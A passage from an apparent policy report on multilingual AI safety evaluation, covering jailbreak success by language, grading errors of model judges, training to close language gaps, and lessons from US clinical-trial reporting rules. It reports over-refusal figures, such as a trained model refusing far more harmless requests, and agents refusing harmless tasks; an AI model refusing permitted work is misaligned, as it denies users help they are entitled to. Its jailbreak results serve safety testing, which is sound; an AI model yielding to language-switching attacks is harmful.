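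Separately, the report tested the models against 30 kinds of attack. Under one of them, Grok 4.1 Fast stayed safe 97% of the time in English and 3% of the time in Chinese. This extreme result doesn't establish Grok's usual gap between the two languages, since an attack can succeed for reasons specific to it. But it does show that a model can be vulnerable even in a well-resourced language.

In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) also built a test for filters, with 51,000 examples in 13 language settings. They wrote the examples directly in each language from local regulations and included harmless requests that mention dangerous subjects, to catch filters that react to single words. This is a more realistic test for a Turkish or Korean service than translated American prompts. But the examples differ between languages, so a lower score in Turkish may only mean that the Turkish examples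 were harder.

### Whether training can close a gap

Reporting a safety gap between languages is more useful if the developer can do something about it. To test whether developers can, Neuwinger and colleagues built training data in 44 languages from 2,000 harmful English prompts. They replaced the words that made each prompt harmful with a blank, translated the rest, and filled the blank with either harmful or harmless terms in the new language. This produced pairs of requests with nearly the same wording, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer.

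They then trained four small open models in two stages. The models first learned from examples of refusals and helpful answers, mixed with general training data. Each model then produced several answers of its own and learned to prefer the better ones. The table shows results for the versions that had already been trained to follow instructions. The safety figures are averages over many languages on test requests kept out of the training data. The last column shows accuracy on a test of school mathematics.

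| Model | Unsafe response rate, before and after | Over-refusal, before and after | Mathematics, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 51.4% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2% → 72.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 68.5% |

After training, every model's average unsafe response rate was at most 3%, so the average could exceed the English rate by at most three points. Safety also improved nearly as much in languages absent from the training data as in those included. A developer might therefore be able to improve safety in Chichewa or Lao without first collecting much data in either.

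After training, Olmo was far safer but refused about seven times as many harmless requests as before, while both Apertus models improved on both measures. All four models got worse at mathematics, which the researchers attributed partly to the quality of the general training data they mixed in. A report that gave only unsafe response rates would make Olmo's training look like a complete success.

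It is unclear how far these results apply to frontier models, because the trained models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and frontier developers already do much more safety training. The researchers also made the training and test prompts with the same method, which probably inflated the results. Still, the experiment is decent evidence that developers can reduce a safety gap between languages before release.

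The study also found a weakness in translated tests. The researchers made another set of prompts that replaced general terms with local ones, such as the names of groups or institutions in the country, and kept the rest of the wording the same. These prompts drew unsafe answers about as often as plain translations did, but fewer than half of the kinds of harmful request that succeeded did so in both versions. A developer who tested only translated prompts would get roughly the right rate of unsafe answers but miss many of the specific failures.

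### From test results to harm in use

In all of these studies, researchers wrote or selected the harmful requests. None measured whether people who use AI in Igbo or Hindi come to more harm than people who use it in English. That depends on how often users of each language make harmful requests, whether a filter intervenes, and what people do with the answers. A model with a large gap in its test results could cause little harm if hardly anyone makes such requests in the language where it is less safe, or a great deal if attackers deliberately use that language.

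Developers have some of the data needed to compare safety across languages. Anthropic, for instance, counts how often its safeguards intervene across all sessions, and could publish that count by language. A low count in Swahili, however, could mean either that Swahili speakers make few harmful requests or that the safeguards fail to recognise them. Checking a sample of the conversations in which the safeguards did not intervene would help show which explanation is right.

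## Whether a score means the same thing in two languages

Comparing a model's unsafe response rates across languages assumes the test works equally well in each. A higher rate in Hindi than in English may mean the model is less safe in Hindi. But a translator may also have changed the meaning of some prompts, or the grader may have misread more of the Hindi answers.

### The joint government test

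Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a joint exercise on this problem in the months up to February 2025, with government testers from Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the European Union also taking part. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists the aims as finding out whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages, and making such tests more consistent.

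*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results for two open-weight models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The testers assembled 699 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (trying to get a model to break its rules). They produced more than 6,000 new translations, partly by machine, and native speakers checked them.

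Singapore ran both models in all ten languages. A third model and human graders in each language both graded each answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and the human grade counted when the two disagreed. An acceptable answer had to be relevant as well as safe, and some of the prompts were harmless, so the acceptability rate is only roughly one minus the unsafe response rate.

On average, human graders accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. For both models, every language scored within about 10 to 15% of English, and most scored slightly below it. English scored lower than other languages on privacy. The highest-scoring language there was about 8 points above English for one model and 14 points above it for the other.

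The gap was much wider for jailbreaking. In Japan's own tests, jailbreak attempts succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and against the other 33% and 23%. South Korea's testers found 127 attempts to which the models gave genuinely different answers in Korean and English. Of these, 98 succeeded only in Korean and 29 only in English.

Most of the results come from a single run, although repeated runs in English and Japanese gave consistent results. Some languages were tested on only some of the prompts. The Cantonese set had 148 of the 699 prompts and none on jailbreaking, the category with the weakest results. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 90% of the ordinary prompts and 60% of the jailbreaking prompts in every language. It would score 79% on the full set and 90% on a set without jailbreaking prompts. The organisers say they may have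 left such languages out of the headline figures, but readers of a table of results by language need to know whether every row covers the same prompts.

The models also often answered in the wrong language. On one set of Japanese prompts, 62% of the answers were in English. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, and another answered half of the Cantonese prompts in English and most of the rest in Mandarin. A score for Telugu therefore partly measures how safe the model is when it writes English. The Telugu grader also marked many answers as harmless only because they were off topic.

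### How grading errors distort a comparison

The model judge disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin Chinese, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including English and Kiswahili, it disagreed on 5% or less. If the testers had relied on the judge alone, as many researchers do, the grading error in some languages could have been as large as the gap they were trying to measure.

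These percentages probably overstate the problem, because they seem to include disputes over whether an answer counts as a refusal. In French, the judge and the human graders disagreed about acceptability 3% of the time and about refusals 8% of the time. Errors in opposite directions also cancel out in an average.

The Japanese errors did not cancel out. On a set of 400 prompts, the human graders marked 81 of one model's answers (20.3%) as unacceptable, while the judge marked only 41 (10.3%), all of them among the same 81. For the other model, the humans marked 7.5% of answers as unacceptable and the judge marked 2.8%.

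The effect of such errors on a measured rate is easy to calculate:

*m* = *s* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*)

Here *r* is the true unsafe response rate, *s* is the share of unsafe answers the judge catches, *f* is the share of safe answers it wrongly flags, and *m* is the rate the developer publishes. For the first model in Japanese, *s* was 41 ÷ 81, or 51%, and *f* was zero.

Suppose that a model's true rate of unsafe answers is 20% in both English and Japanese, and that the judge catches 95% of unsafe answers in English and 51% in Japanese. The published rates would be 19% and about 10%, so the model would look nearly twice as safe in Japanese. If the true rates were 10% in English and 20% in Japanese, the published rates would be 9.5% and about 10%, which would hide most of the difference.

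A developer can correct for this by having people grade a sample of answers in each language, estimating *s* and *f*, and solving for the true rate: *r* = (*m* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*). But the correction may not carry over from one model to another. The judge caught 51% of the first model's unacceptable answers in Japanese but only 37% of the second's. Applying the first model's correction to the second would give a rate of 5.4%, still well below the 7.5% the human graders found.

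The most common cause of disagreement was answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, which the judge often graded as acceptable. In Farsi, the judge also missed refusals unless they came at the start of the answer, and many Farsi refusals began with an explanation. Vij and colleagues note that French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi speakers may find a direct refusal impolite.

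Human grades are a better standard, but they have problems too. The Japanese graders could see the judge's verdicts while they worked, which may have biased their own grades towards the judge's. The four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and one sometimes changed a grade on a second reading. Only one person graded the Telugu answers. More than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in what the models wrote, and the rest, up to a fifth, came from the graders.

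### Whether newer judges are more reliable

The governments ran a second exercise on agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 156 tasks in each of nine languages. This time the testers used two models as judges and kept their verdicts off the graders' main worksheet.

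Disagreement was higher than before, ranging from 15% to 36% across languages for the larger judge and from 23% to 41% for a smaller one whose developer claims support only for English. It was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Both judges were usually more lenient than the human graders, but stricter in Mandarin Chinese. Comparing languages with either judge would therefore make results in Mandarin look worse than they are and results in most of the other languages look better.

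The agents in the exercise could also fail a harmless task by refusing it or by using the tools incorrectly, and they failed about 30% of the harmless tasks even in English. A low pass rate in Telugu could thus mean that the agent was dangerous, too cautious or incompetent.

Outside government, many researchers never check their model judges in the languages where errors are most likely. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used such judges in several languages or in low-resource ones. In 23 of them, the judge was compared with human or reference grades in at least one language, but some of these checked only English, where the judge is least likely to fail. Of the ten papers with no check, three graded answers in low-resource languages. The survey also cites a study of 25 languages in which a judge's verdicts on translations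 of the same texts had an average consistency score of about 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* reports an unsafe response rate of 24% for one group of prompts in Yoruba. That rate is based on six answers that a model judge marked as unsafe. It could be misleading because no Yoruba speaker reviewed them.

Judges seem to agree more with people and with each other when the question is simpler. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), native speakers of Indian languages agreed with a judge more often when it chose between "safe" and "unsafe" than when it gave finer scores. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that different judges agreed fairly well on whether an answer was a refusal, but much less on whether it was culturally sensitive. The second finding is harder to reconcile with the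 joint test, where the judge missed many refusals in Japanese and Farsi. The difference may lie in how direct the refusals were.

Translating the judge's instructions may also help. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) found that adapting them to the language being graded made a difference outside English, but rewording them in English changed almost nothing. Judges work well in many languages. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), three judges typically matched human graders on more than 85% of answers, although they did noticeably worse in Igbo.

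A judge can agree with human graders 85% or even 95% of the time and still miss many unsafe answers, because unsafe answers are rare. If 5% of answers are unsafe, a judge that marked every answer as safe would agree with the graders 95% of the time and catch none of the unsafe ones. A developer that reports by language should therefore publish, for each language, the share of unsafe answers its judge catches and the share of safe answers it wrongly flags.

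### Separating the model from the prompt and the language

Even with perfect grading, a model could have a high unsafe response rate in Swahili because it is weak in Swahili, because Swahili is hard for all models, or because a few of the prompts became harder to refuse in translation. In a Stanford study from May 2026, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with a method from educational testing.

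Item response theory estimates a student's ability and a question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Test designers also use it to look for differential item functioning, which occurs when a question is harder for students in one group than for equally able students in another. For example, a mathematics problem about baseball scores may be harder for students who have never seen the game, even if they are just as good at mathematics.

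In the Stanford study, the students are AI models and the questions are the 315 harmful prompts of the MultiJail benchmark in each of ten languages. Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models from five companies at up to four settings for how random their answers are, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each language, for a total of 1.9 million answers. The study models the chance that an answer is safe as:

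P(safe) = σ( *α*ᵢ [ (*θ*ⱼ + *δ*ⱼₗ) − (*β*ᵢ + *γ*ₗ + *τ*ᵢₗ) ] )

The subscripts stand for prompt *i*, configuration *j* and language *l*. The function σ turns any number into a probability, which is 50% when the model's safety equals the prompt's total difficulty.

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| *θ* | The model's general safety |
| *δ* | How much safer or less safe this model is in this language |
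| *β* | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English |
| *γ* | How much harder the language makes prompts in general |
| *τ* | The extra difficulty of this prompt in this language |
| *α* | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

The term *τ* captures differential item functioning. English is the reference language, so *δ*, *γ* and *τ* are all zero in English.

If a prompt has *α* = 2 and *β* = 0, and a model has *θ* = 1, the chance of a safe answer in English is σ(2), or 88%. In a language with *γ* = 0.2 and no other adjustments, it falls to 83%. But if this prompt also has an extra difficulty of *τ* = 1.5 in that language, the chance drops to 20%. A published average would show only that the language's score had fallen, whereas the separate terms show that this prompt is responsible. Someone should therefore check its translation before retraining the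 model.

Most of the extra difficulty was specific to individual prompts. Language and type of harm together explained only 8.2% of the variation in *τ*. The prompts with the largest values tended to involve physical harms such as theft and weapons, and were more common in Javanese and Swahili than in the other languages.

The method can also change how models rank. When Zhang and colleagues ordered the 61 configurations by estimated general safety rather than by overall unsafe response rate, 43% moved by at least ten places. The raw rate is still the better guide for a Swahili speaker, who wants to know how often the model gives unsafe answers in Swahili, whatever the reason. The estimates are more useful to a developer trying to find the cause.

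### Models that are least safe in English

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations. If safety did not differ by language, English would come last by chance in about six. The 22 were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. The configurations are not independent, since several are the same model at different settings, but the proportion was almost the same with one setting per model (6 of 16).

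Grok's unsafe response rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. DeepSeek's overall rate was only about 3%, which leaves little room for a gap between languages. The GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would suggest.

To check whether Grok looked safer outside English only because it misunderstood the requests, the researchers had another model flag answers in four languages that showed a failure to understand. These were most common in Javanese, at about 4%. Removing them raised Grok's unsafe response rate in Javanese only slightly, from 15.4% to 16.1%, and the rate in English was still at least six points higher than in any of the three low-resource languages.

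This check rules out the simplest explanation, but it would miss some misunderstandings. An answer counted as genuine if the model engaged with the content at all, so an answer could pass even if the model misread the harmful part of the request. The researchers ran the full check only on Grok.

Another possible explanation for English being the least safe language is that MultiJail consists of English prompts and their translations, and the prompts may work best in English. Zhang and colleagues doubt this, partly because the same prompts did not produce the pattern in every company's models. They also repeated the analysis on a second benchmark, XSafety, where English was least safe for 22 of 53 configurations. But eight fewer Grok configurations showed the pattern on XSafety than on MultiJail, and eight GPT configurations showed it only on XSafety. Some models do seem to be least safe in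 English, but which ones depends partly on the prompts.

### How much translation errors matter

Average translation quality, measured automatically, explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ*. The automatic measures matched native speakers' ratings poorly, especially in Chinese, which weakens this result. But native speakers' ratings of 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali were even less closely related to *τ*.

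Individual errors mattered much more. The native speakers rated 40 of the 945 translations as poor or unintelligible, and six of these were among the prompts with the most extreme values of *τ*. One of the six used a word for medicine in place of a word for illegal drugs. A model that answers the harmless question it received can then be marked as unsafe, which makes it look less safe in that language than it is.

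Some accurately translated prompts also behaved differently. Native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme values of *τ* and found a cultural mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution that means little in Thailand. The sample was small and the prompts were unusual, so this is weak evidence of how common such mismatches are.

Developers would probably gain more from having translators check the outliers than from having them make every translation slightly smoother, because a few bad prompts can matter a lot when failure rates are low. If a model fails 2% of 300 prompts in one language, that is six failures, and three mistranslated prompts could account for half of them.

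### What the method assumes

The researchers have to make further assumptions about how much of a difference between languages belongs to each term in the equation, because more data cannot settle this. If every prompt is harder in Swahili, they could attribute this to the language (*γ*) or to each of the prompts (*τ*), and the predictions would be identical. Adding the same amount to *γ* and to every model's *δ* also leaves the predictions unchanged.

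One of these assumptions is that a set of anchor prompts is about equally hard in every language, after allowing for the language's general difficulty. To choose them, the researchers first dropped prompts that nearly every model handled safely or nearly every model failed. From the rest, they picked the 40 whose statistical behaviour differed least between English and the other languages, and constrained *τ* to be close to zero for these. For the other prompts, they assumed that most values of *τ* are small and a few are large.

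Zhang and colleagues found no prompts that were stable across all ten languages when they used the standard method of choosing anchors, so they devised their own. They tested it on simulated data, where they knew which prompts had changed. When half the prompts had changed, some becoming harder and others easier in equal measure, only 4% of the chosen anchors were faulty. When all the changed prompts had become harder, 60% were faulty, which is worse than choosing at random. With a mixture based on their estimates from real data, 27% were faulty.

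The method could fail badly if translation made most prompts harder to refuse in the same way, because the researchers would then mistake a fault in the test for a property of the language. They also assume that a single underlying trait governs how a model handles all types of harm. The evidence for this was strong on MultiJail but borderline on XSafety.

The broad findings depended less on these choices than the details did. When the researchers used each of the other nine languages as the reference, English was still the least safe language for 19 to 22 configurations. But the resulting lists of the 100 most affected prompts shared only a little over half their entries on average. The English reversal is therefore fairly solid, but an estimate for a particular prompt in a particular language is only a reason to investigate further.

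The results also depend on the judge, GPT-5.2. Two human graders agreed with it on 93.2% and 96.6% of 300 answers, but they relied on machine translation for several of the languages. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge raised GPT-4o mini's unsafe response rate from 6.6% to 9.7%. Three model judges agreed with one another least in Javanese, one of the languages that added the most difficulty to prompts.

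Even with a method that separates these effects, a developer would have to run at least some tests in a language to estimate the overall rate of safe answers in it. When Zhang and colleagues left out a whole language, their model could still rank answers by how likely they were to be safe, scoring 0.875 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But this score measures only the order, so a model could rank every prompt correctly in Igbo and still get the overall rate wrong by ten percentage points.

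### What counts as one language

A result labelled "Cantonese" could come from several different tests. Cantonese has no standard written form, and people write it in traditional or simplified characters depending on where they live. In the joint government test, the Canadian team translated the prompts into the Hong Kong dialect in traditional characters and graded the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Using that standard made some prompts invalid, including a request for a poem already out of copyright in Canada.

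The Farsi prompts were formal, but people often write to chatbots informally, and informal Farsi is substantially different. The test also left out Dari and Tajik, close relatives of Farsi that millions of people speak in Afghanistan and Tajikistan. Malay has two scripts, and the models' answers sometimes drifted into Indonesian. If a developer tested every dialect and script separately, the number of tests would grow very quickly. The developer could at least state which variety, script and level of formality each result covers.

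Many people also mix languages in one message. Telugu speakers often write Telugu in Roman letters online or add English and Hindi words. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters which part of a harmful request is in another language. They put one of two parts into Chinese or Spanish and left the rest in English, using 190 requests that they could translate in every combination.

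For Mistral Small 4, the refusal rate differed by 13.7 percentage points depending on which part was in Spanish. GPT-5.4 mini's refusal rates changed by less than two points. In the main analysis, which covered Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, the differences were at most about five points and could have been chance. The Mistral result came from a further exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating. If it is confirmed, a developer could report good results in both English and Spanish and still miss a weakness that appears when people combine the two languages.

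### Translated and native-written prompts

Translated prompts make comparison possible, because every language gets roughly the same questions. But they limit the test to harms that someone thought of in English. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) instead uses 25 types of harm for each country, based on that country's institutions, online platforms and laws. Such a test can reveal how a model handles a local fraud scheme that no American benchmark includes. But as with BABELSAFE, its scores are hard to compare between countries.

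Adapting translated prompts to local conditions is a compromise. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, local terms lowered the unsafe response rate of most leading models, in five of seven cases on one set of prompts and six of seven on another. They raised the rate for Apertus 8B and for the version of Olmo trained to follow instructions. A developer therefore cannot assume that plain translations either understate or overstate the danger.

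*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers a possible reason why plain translations and localised prompts often give similar overall rates. Within a low-resource language, models' internal representations of the two were very similar, but both were only weakly connected to the representations that separate harmful from harmless requests in English. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that changing the language matters more than adding local detail.

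A developer could use both a set of translated prompts to compare languages and a smaller set written by native speakers to find local failures. It would need to publish the two results separately, because only the translated prompts allow a fair comparison.

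## What happened when clinical trials had to include and report by group

Even if a law required developers to publish a result for every language, the public might learn little, because developers might omit some languages and test others with too few prompts. US medicine has had inclusion and reporting rules since 1993. They cover sex, race, ethnicity and age rather than language, and auditors have counted how often researchers complied with several of the older ones.

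The rules come from two agencies with different powers. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for research and can refuse money to a trial that doesn't meet its conditions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a drug, mostly based on trials the company paid for. The phase III trials in the table are large, late-stage tests of whether a treatment works.

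| Year | Rule | Who takes part | Results by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | FDA guideline | Kept most women who could become pregnant out of early drug trials | No requirement |
| 1993 | FDA guideline | Lifted that restriction | FDA expects an analysis by sex |
| 1993 | NIH Revitalization Act | Women and minorities must take part in NIH-funded clinical research | Phase III trials must allow a "valid analysis" of differences |
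| 1998 | FDA demographic rule | No requirement | Drug applications must present results by sex, age and race |
| 2012 | Section 907 of the FDA Safety and Innovation Act | No requirement | FDA must investigate who takes part and whether results by group exist |
| 2017 | NIH policy amendment | No change | Researchers must post phase III results by sex and by race or ethnicity |
| 2022 | Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA) | Companies must set enrolment goals in a diversity action plan (not yet in effect) | No new requirement |

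### Keeping women out, and letting them back in

The sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960. With that in mind, the FDA advised companies in 1977 to keep women who could become pregnant out of the first stages of drug testing. It made an exception for life-threatening diseases, and women could join later trials once there was some evidence that the drug worked and animal studies had checked its effects on reproduction. But the FDA defined the excluded group very broadly, to include single women and women who used contraception.

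The guideline protected fetuses during early trials, but women still took the drugs after approval, often at doses companies had worked out mainly in men. In 1992 Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, found that for more than 60% of the recently approved drugs it examined, women made up a smaller share of trial participants than of patients with the disease. The FDA lifted the restriction in July 1993 and told companies it expected them to study both sexes and look for differences. It still did not require companies to include women in the earliest trials.

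An AI developer could repeat the mistake by dropping official support for a language. If the law requires results only for supported languages, a company with a poor result in Amharic can take Amharic off its list while the model goes on answering people who write in it. Basing the duty on how much people use a language would close that gap. The comparison is imperfect because the FDA feared that the trial itself would cause harm, whereas a safety test in Amharic puts no patient at risk. A developer therefore has less excuse for leaving the language out.

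### What counts as a "valid analysis"

NIH had encouraged researchers to include women since 1986, but the policy had little effect, and in 1993 Congress made inclusion a legal requirement. *Mental health research and evaluation in multicultural Australia* summarises the conditions. NIH may return an application unread if it leaves out minorities without a valid reason, and cost does not count as one. Researchers may leave a group out if taking part would be inappropriate for its members' health or for the purpose of the study, or if substantial data already show that the group responds no differently.

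For phase III trials, the Act also requires a design that allows a "valid analysis" of whether the treatment affects women or minorities differently. Under NIH's guidelines, an analysis is valid if it is unbiased, meaning that it would give the right answer on average if researchers repeated the trial many times. That requires random assignment, fair assessment of outcomes and sound statistics. An analysis can therefore be valid even if the trial is too small to have high statistical power, the chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists.

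An unbiased result can still be close to useless, even when it comes from an analysis that NIH would call valid. Suppose a developer picks 20 harmful Yoruba prompts at random, and the model's true unsafe response rate in Yoruba is 10%. There is a 12% chance (0.9 to the 20th power) that the model answers all 20 safely and the developer publishes a rate of zero, and a 13% chance that the published rate is 20% or more.

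NIH had a practical reason for its reading, since trials with high statistical power for every group would often have been too large to run. It requires a trial to be large enough to answer its main question in each group only if earlier evidence suggests an important difference between them. If the evidence suggests no difference, NIH encourages researchers to include the groups but does not make them choose participants on that basis. If nobody knows whether the groups differ, the trial must include enough people for a valid analysis but does not need high power.

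A language rule could use the same three levels. A developer would run large tests in languages where earlier models had shown a gap, and smaller tests where the evidence was unclear. But human biology hardly changes between trials, while developers retrain their models every few months. Evidence that last year's model was weak in Igbo, or fine in Korean, is therefore a much less reliable guide to this year's model than earlier clinical trials are to later ones.

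### Reporting to regulators and to the public

The FDA's 1998 demographic rule requires companies to break down the safety and effectiveness results in a drug application by sex, age and race. They must also tell the FDA each year how many people from each group have joined their trials. The rule does not require companies to enrol a minimum number from any group or run extra studies.

Companies did not always meet even this fairly light requirement. In 2001, the General Accounting Office found that about a third of the drug applications it examined lacked the separate results for men and women that the rule required, and nearly 40% of the annual reports lacked the demographic figures. The FDA had no reliable system for detecting these omissions. Women made up 52% of participants in the trials behind these applications, so in many cases the companies had the data but hadn't presented it.

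The same could easily happen with system cards, whose layout differs between developers. A regulator could supply a standard table with one row per language, which would make missing results obvious. That would be easier than in medicine, where one application can combine dozens of trials that recorded race in different ways.

Congress returned to the subject in 2012, when it directed the FDA to investigate how well trials included people of different sexes, ages, races and ethnicities, and whether safety and effectiveness data existed for each group, as FDA Law Blog's *Clinical Research Representation* (2025) recounts. The FDA followed its investigation with an action plan in 2014 and then Drug Trials Snapshots, public web pages on newly approved drugs. Each page shows who took part in the main trials and whether benefits or side effects differed by sex, race or age. If a group was too small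 to tell, the FDA notes that on the page.

A Snapshot is probably the best existing template for a public report of results by language. The regulator writes it from data it already holds, in the same format for every product, so the company cannot decide which groups to show. No US agency holds comparable data on AI models. The European Commission's AI Office comes closer, but the safety reports it receives need not contain results by language.

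Since the end of 2017, NIH has required researchers who run NIH-funded phase III trials covered by federal registration rules to post results by sex and by race or ethnicity on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. *Demographic representation in clinical trials for cell-based therapy* traces this requirement to the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Before the 2017 change, researchers had to design these trials to allow analysis by group, but the public might never see the analysis. Similarly, Anthropic's recent system cards report a single average, so the public may not see results by language.

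### Diversity action plans

FDORA, which became law in December 2022, requires companies to send the FDA a diversity action plan before they start a phase III drug trial or another pivotal study, meaning one used to decide whether to approve a product. According to Crowell & Moring's *After Trump Executive Orders, FDA Removes Diversity Guidance From Website*, the company uses the plan to set enrolment goals by age group, sex, race and ethnicity, and to explain why it chose them and how it means to reach them.

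Companies propose their own goals under the law, which imposes no quotas. If a company misses its goals, the FDA gains no power to order another study after approval, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Diversity Action Plans Required Under US Funding Bill*. The FDA can also waive the requirement, for example where a plan would be impracticable. According to Pink Sheet's *Diversity Action Plans Should Be Brief And Waiver Requests Filed Early*, the FDA expected to grant waivers only rarely.

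Congress also made the start date depend on the FDA. The duty covers trials that begin enrolling at least 180 days after the agency publishes final guidance on the plans (CenterWatch, *FDA Delivers Long-Anticipated Guidance on Diversity Action Plans*). Schneider (2024) reported in *FDA misses congressional deadline to update clinical trial diversity guidance* that the FDA was already late with the first draft. The agency issued that draft, *Diversity Action Plans to Improve Enrollment of Participants from Underrepresented Populations* (2024), in June 2024, and the final version was due a year later.

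In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, and within days the FDA took the draft off its website without explanation. *Status check* (DiAngelo, 2025) lists what the agency removed and what it kept. The 1993 guideline on sex differences stayed up, and so did a 2020 guidance on widening enrolment, perhaps because the 2020 guidance did not focus on race and ethnicity.

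The draft was restored because of a lawsuit over a slightly different issue. The government's personnel office had told agencies to remove web pages that promoted "gender ideology", and a doctors' group, Doctors for America, sued after many health pages disappeared. A federal judge ordered the agencies to restore them on 11 February 2025. The FDA put the draft guidance back the next day, according to AgencyIQ's *FDA begins restoring some documents following court order*. In the final ruling in July, the judge found that the personnel office had exceeded its authority, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management*. No one appealed before the deadline.

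The court could restore a web page, but it had no reason to make the FDA finish the guidance. The page now carries a notice in which the administration rejects its contents, and the document is still marked as a draft and "not for implementation". In *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (June 2026), Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues wrote that the FDA had not restored the guidance. They probably wrote this because the page was live but the document was unavailable. The Front Room, an unofficial archive of regulatory documents, noted in May that the link to the file was dead.

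The FDA has since finished a different document, *Enhancing Participation in Clinical Trials* (2025). It recommends that companies enrol people who resemble the drug's likely users in sex, race, ethnicity, age, location, other illnesses and organ function. King & Spalding notes in *FDA Issues New Guidance for Enhancing Participation in Drug Clinical Trials* (2025) that the guidance does not explicitly mention diversity. The guidance does not require companies to submit a plan, and it does not start the 180-day period.

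Support for the plans has crossed party lines. AJMC's *Why Cutting Trial Red Tape Won't Fix Clinical Trial Design* (2026) reports that congressional Republicans pressed the FDA to keep implementing the law while distancing themselves from the language of diversity programmes. They put the instruction in a report accompanying a funding bill that the House passed in June 2026. Agencies usually follow such reports, but Newberger and colleagues note that the reports are not legally binding.

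In late 2026, almost four years after Congress passed it, the requirement is still law but has never taken effect. Companies nevertheless submitted several hundred plans voluntarily in fiscal years 2023 and 2024, according to *FDA Diversity Action Plan in 2026* (2026) by Decentrialz, a company that recruits trial participants. World Pharma Today reports that 13% of the 91 cancer trial plans the FDA reviewed lacked required elements.

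A legislature that wants reporting by language should therefore not make the whole duty depend on a document that a regulator may never publish. It could write a basic table into the law and let the regulator refine the format later. The political risk may be smaller for language than for race, but there is still some. President Trump made English the official language of the United States by executive order in March 2025, and a later administration could object to a federal rule about other languages.

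Vague guidance also causes problems. In *Strategies for enhancing participation of underrepresented patient populations in cancer clinical trials*, people at organisations with a good record on enrolment said they still could not tell which trials the FDA's advice covered or what it meant by "diverse", and they wanted to know which groups should come first. AI developers would have the same problem on a larger scale, with thousands of languages to choose from, unless the rule named the languages or gave a formula for choosing them.

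### Whether enrolment changed

Women's enrolment has improved. Geller, Koch and colleagues examined federally funded randomised trials published in leading medical journals in 2009 and 2015. Among trials open to both sexes, the median share of women rose from 37% to 46%. About 15% of the 2015 trials still had fewer than 30% women.

The Snapshots show a similar pattern. Women made up 40% of participants in the trials for new drugs approved in 2015 and 56% in the trials for those approved in 2020. The share of Black participants rose from 5% to 8%, still well below their share of the US population, about 13%. These figures depend heavily on which drugs are approved each year. For drugs approved in 2019, 72% of participants were women, partly because of large trials of an osteoporosis drug in women past menopause. Many participants live outside the United States, so the US population is only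 a rough benchmark.

Progress has been slower in some fields. *Equity and representation in oncology clinical evidence for FDA-approved treatments* found that the representation of women in the trials behind cancer drug approvals improved modestly, but there was no statistically significant gain for Black or Hispanic patients, and the share of older adults fell slightly. The study period ended in 2024, too early for FDORA to have had much effect. *How Sex and Race/Ethnicity Influence Interventional Cardiology Outcomes* concludes that women are still inadequately represented in heart research, more than 30 years after the NIH Revitalization Act.

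Minority representation looks better in children's trials. *Reporting and Representation of Participant Race and Ethnicity* examined 363 NIH-funded trials in children and found that minority groups made up a larger share of participants than of the US population. The paper attributes this to NIH's policies. That may be right, but the study covered only NIH-funded trials and had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of the policies from other factors, such as the location of the children's hospitals that run such trials.

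The rules probably helped, particularly where NIH could withhold money, but nobody can say by how much, because these figures don't show what would have happened without the rules. More women have also become doctors and researchers since 1993, and attitudes have changed.

Enrolment is the part of the clinical trial record least relevant to language models, because test prompts are easier to obtain than patients. A requirement to test across languages should therefore work faster than the inclusion requirement did in medicine, and leaving out a language would be harder to excuse.

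### Whether reporting changed

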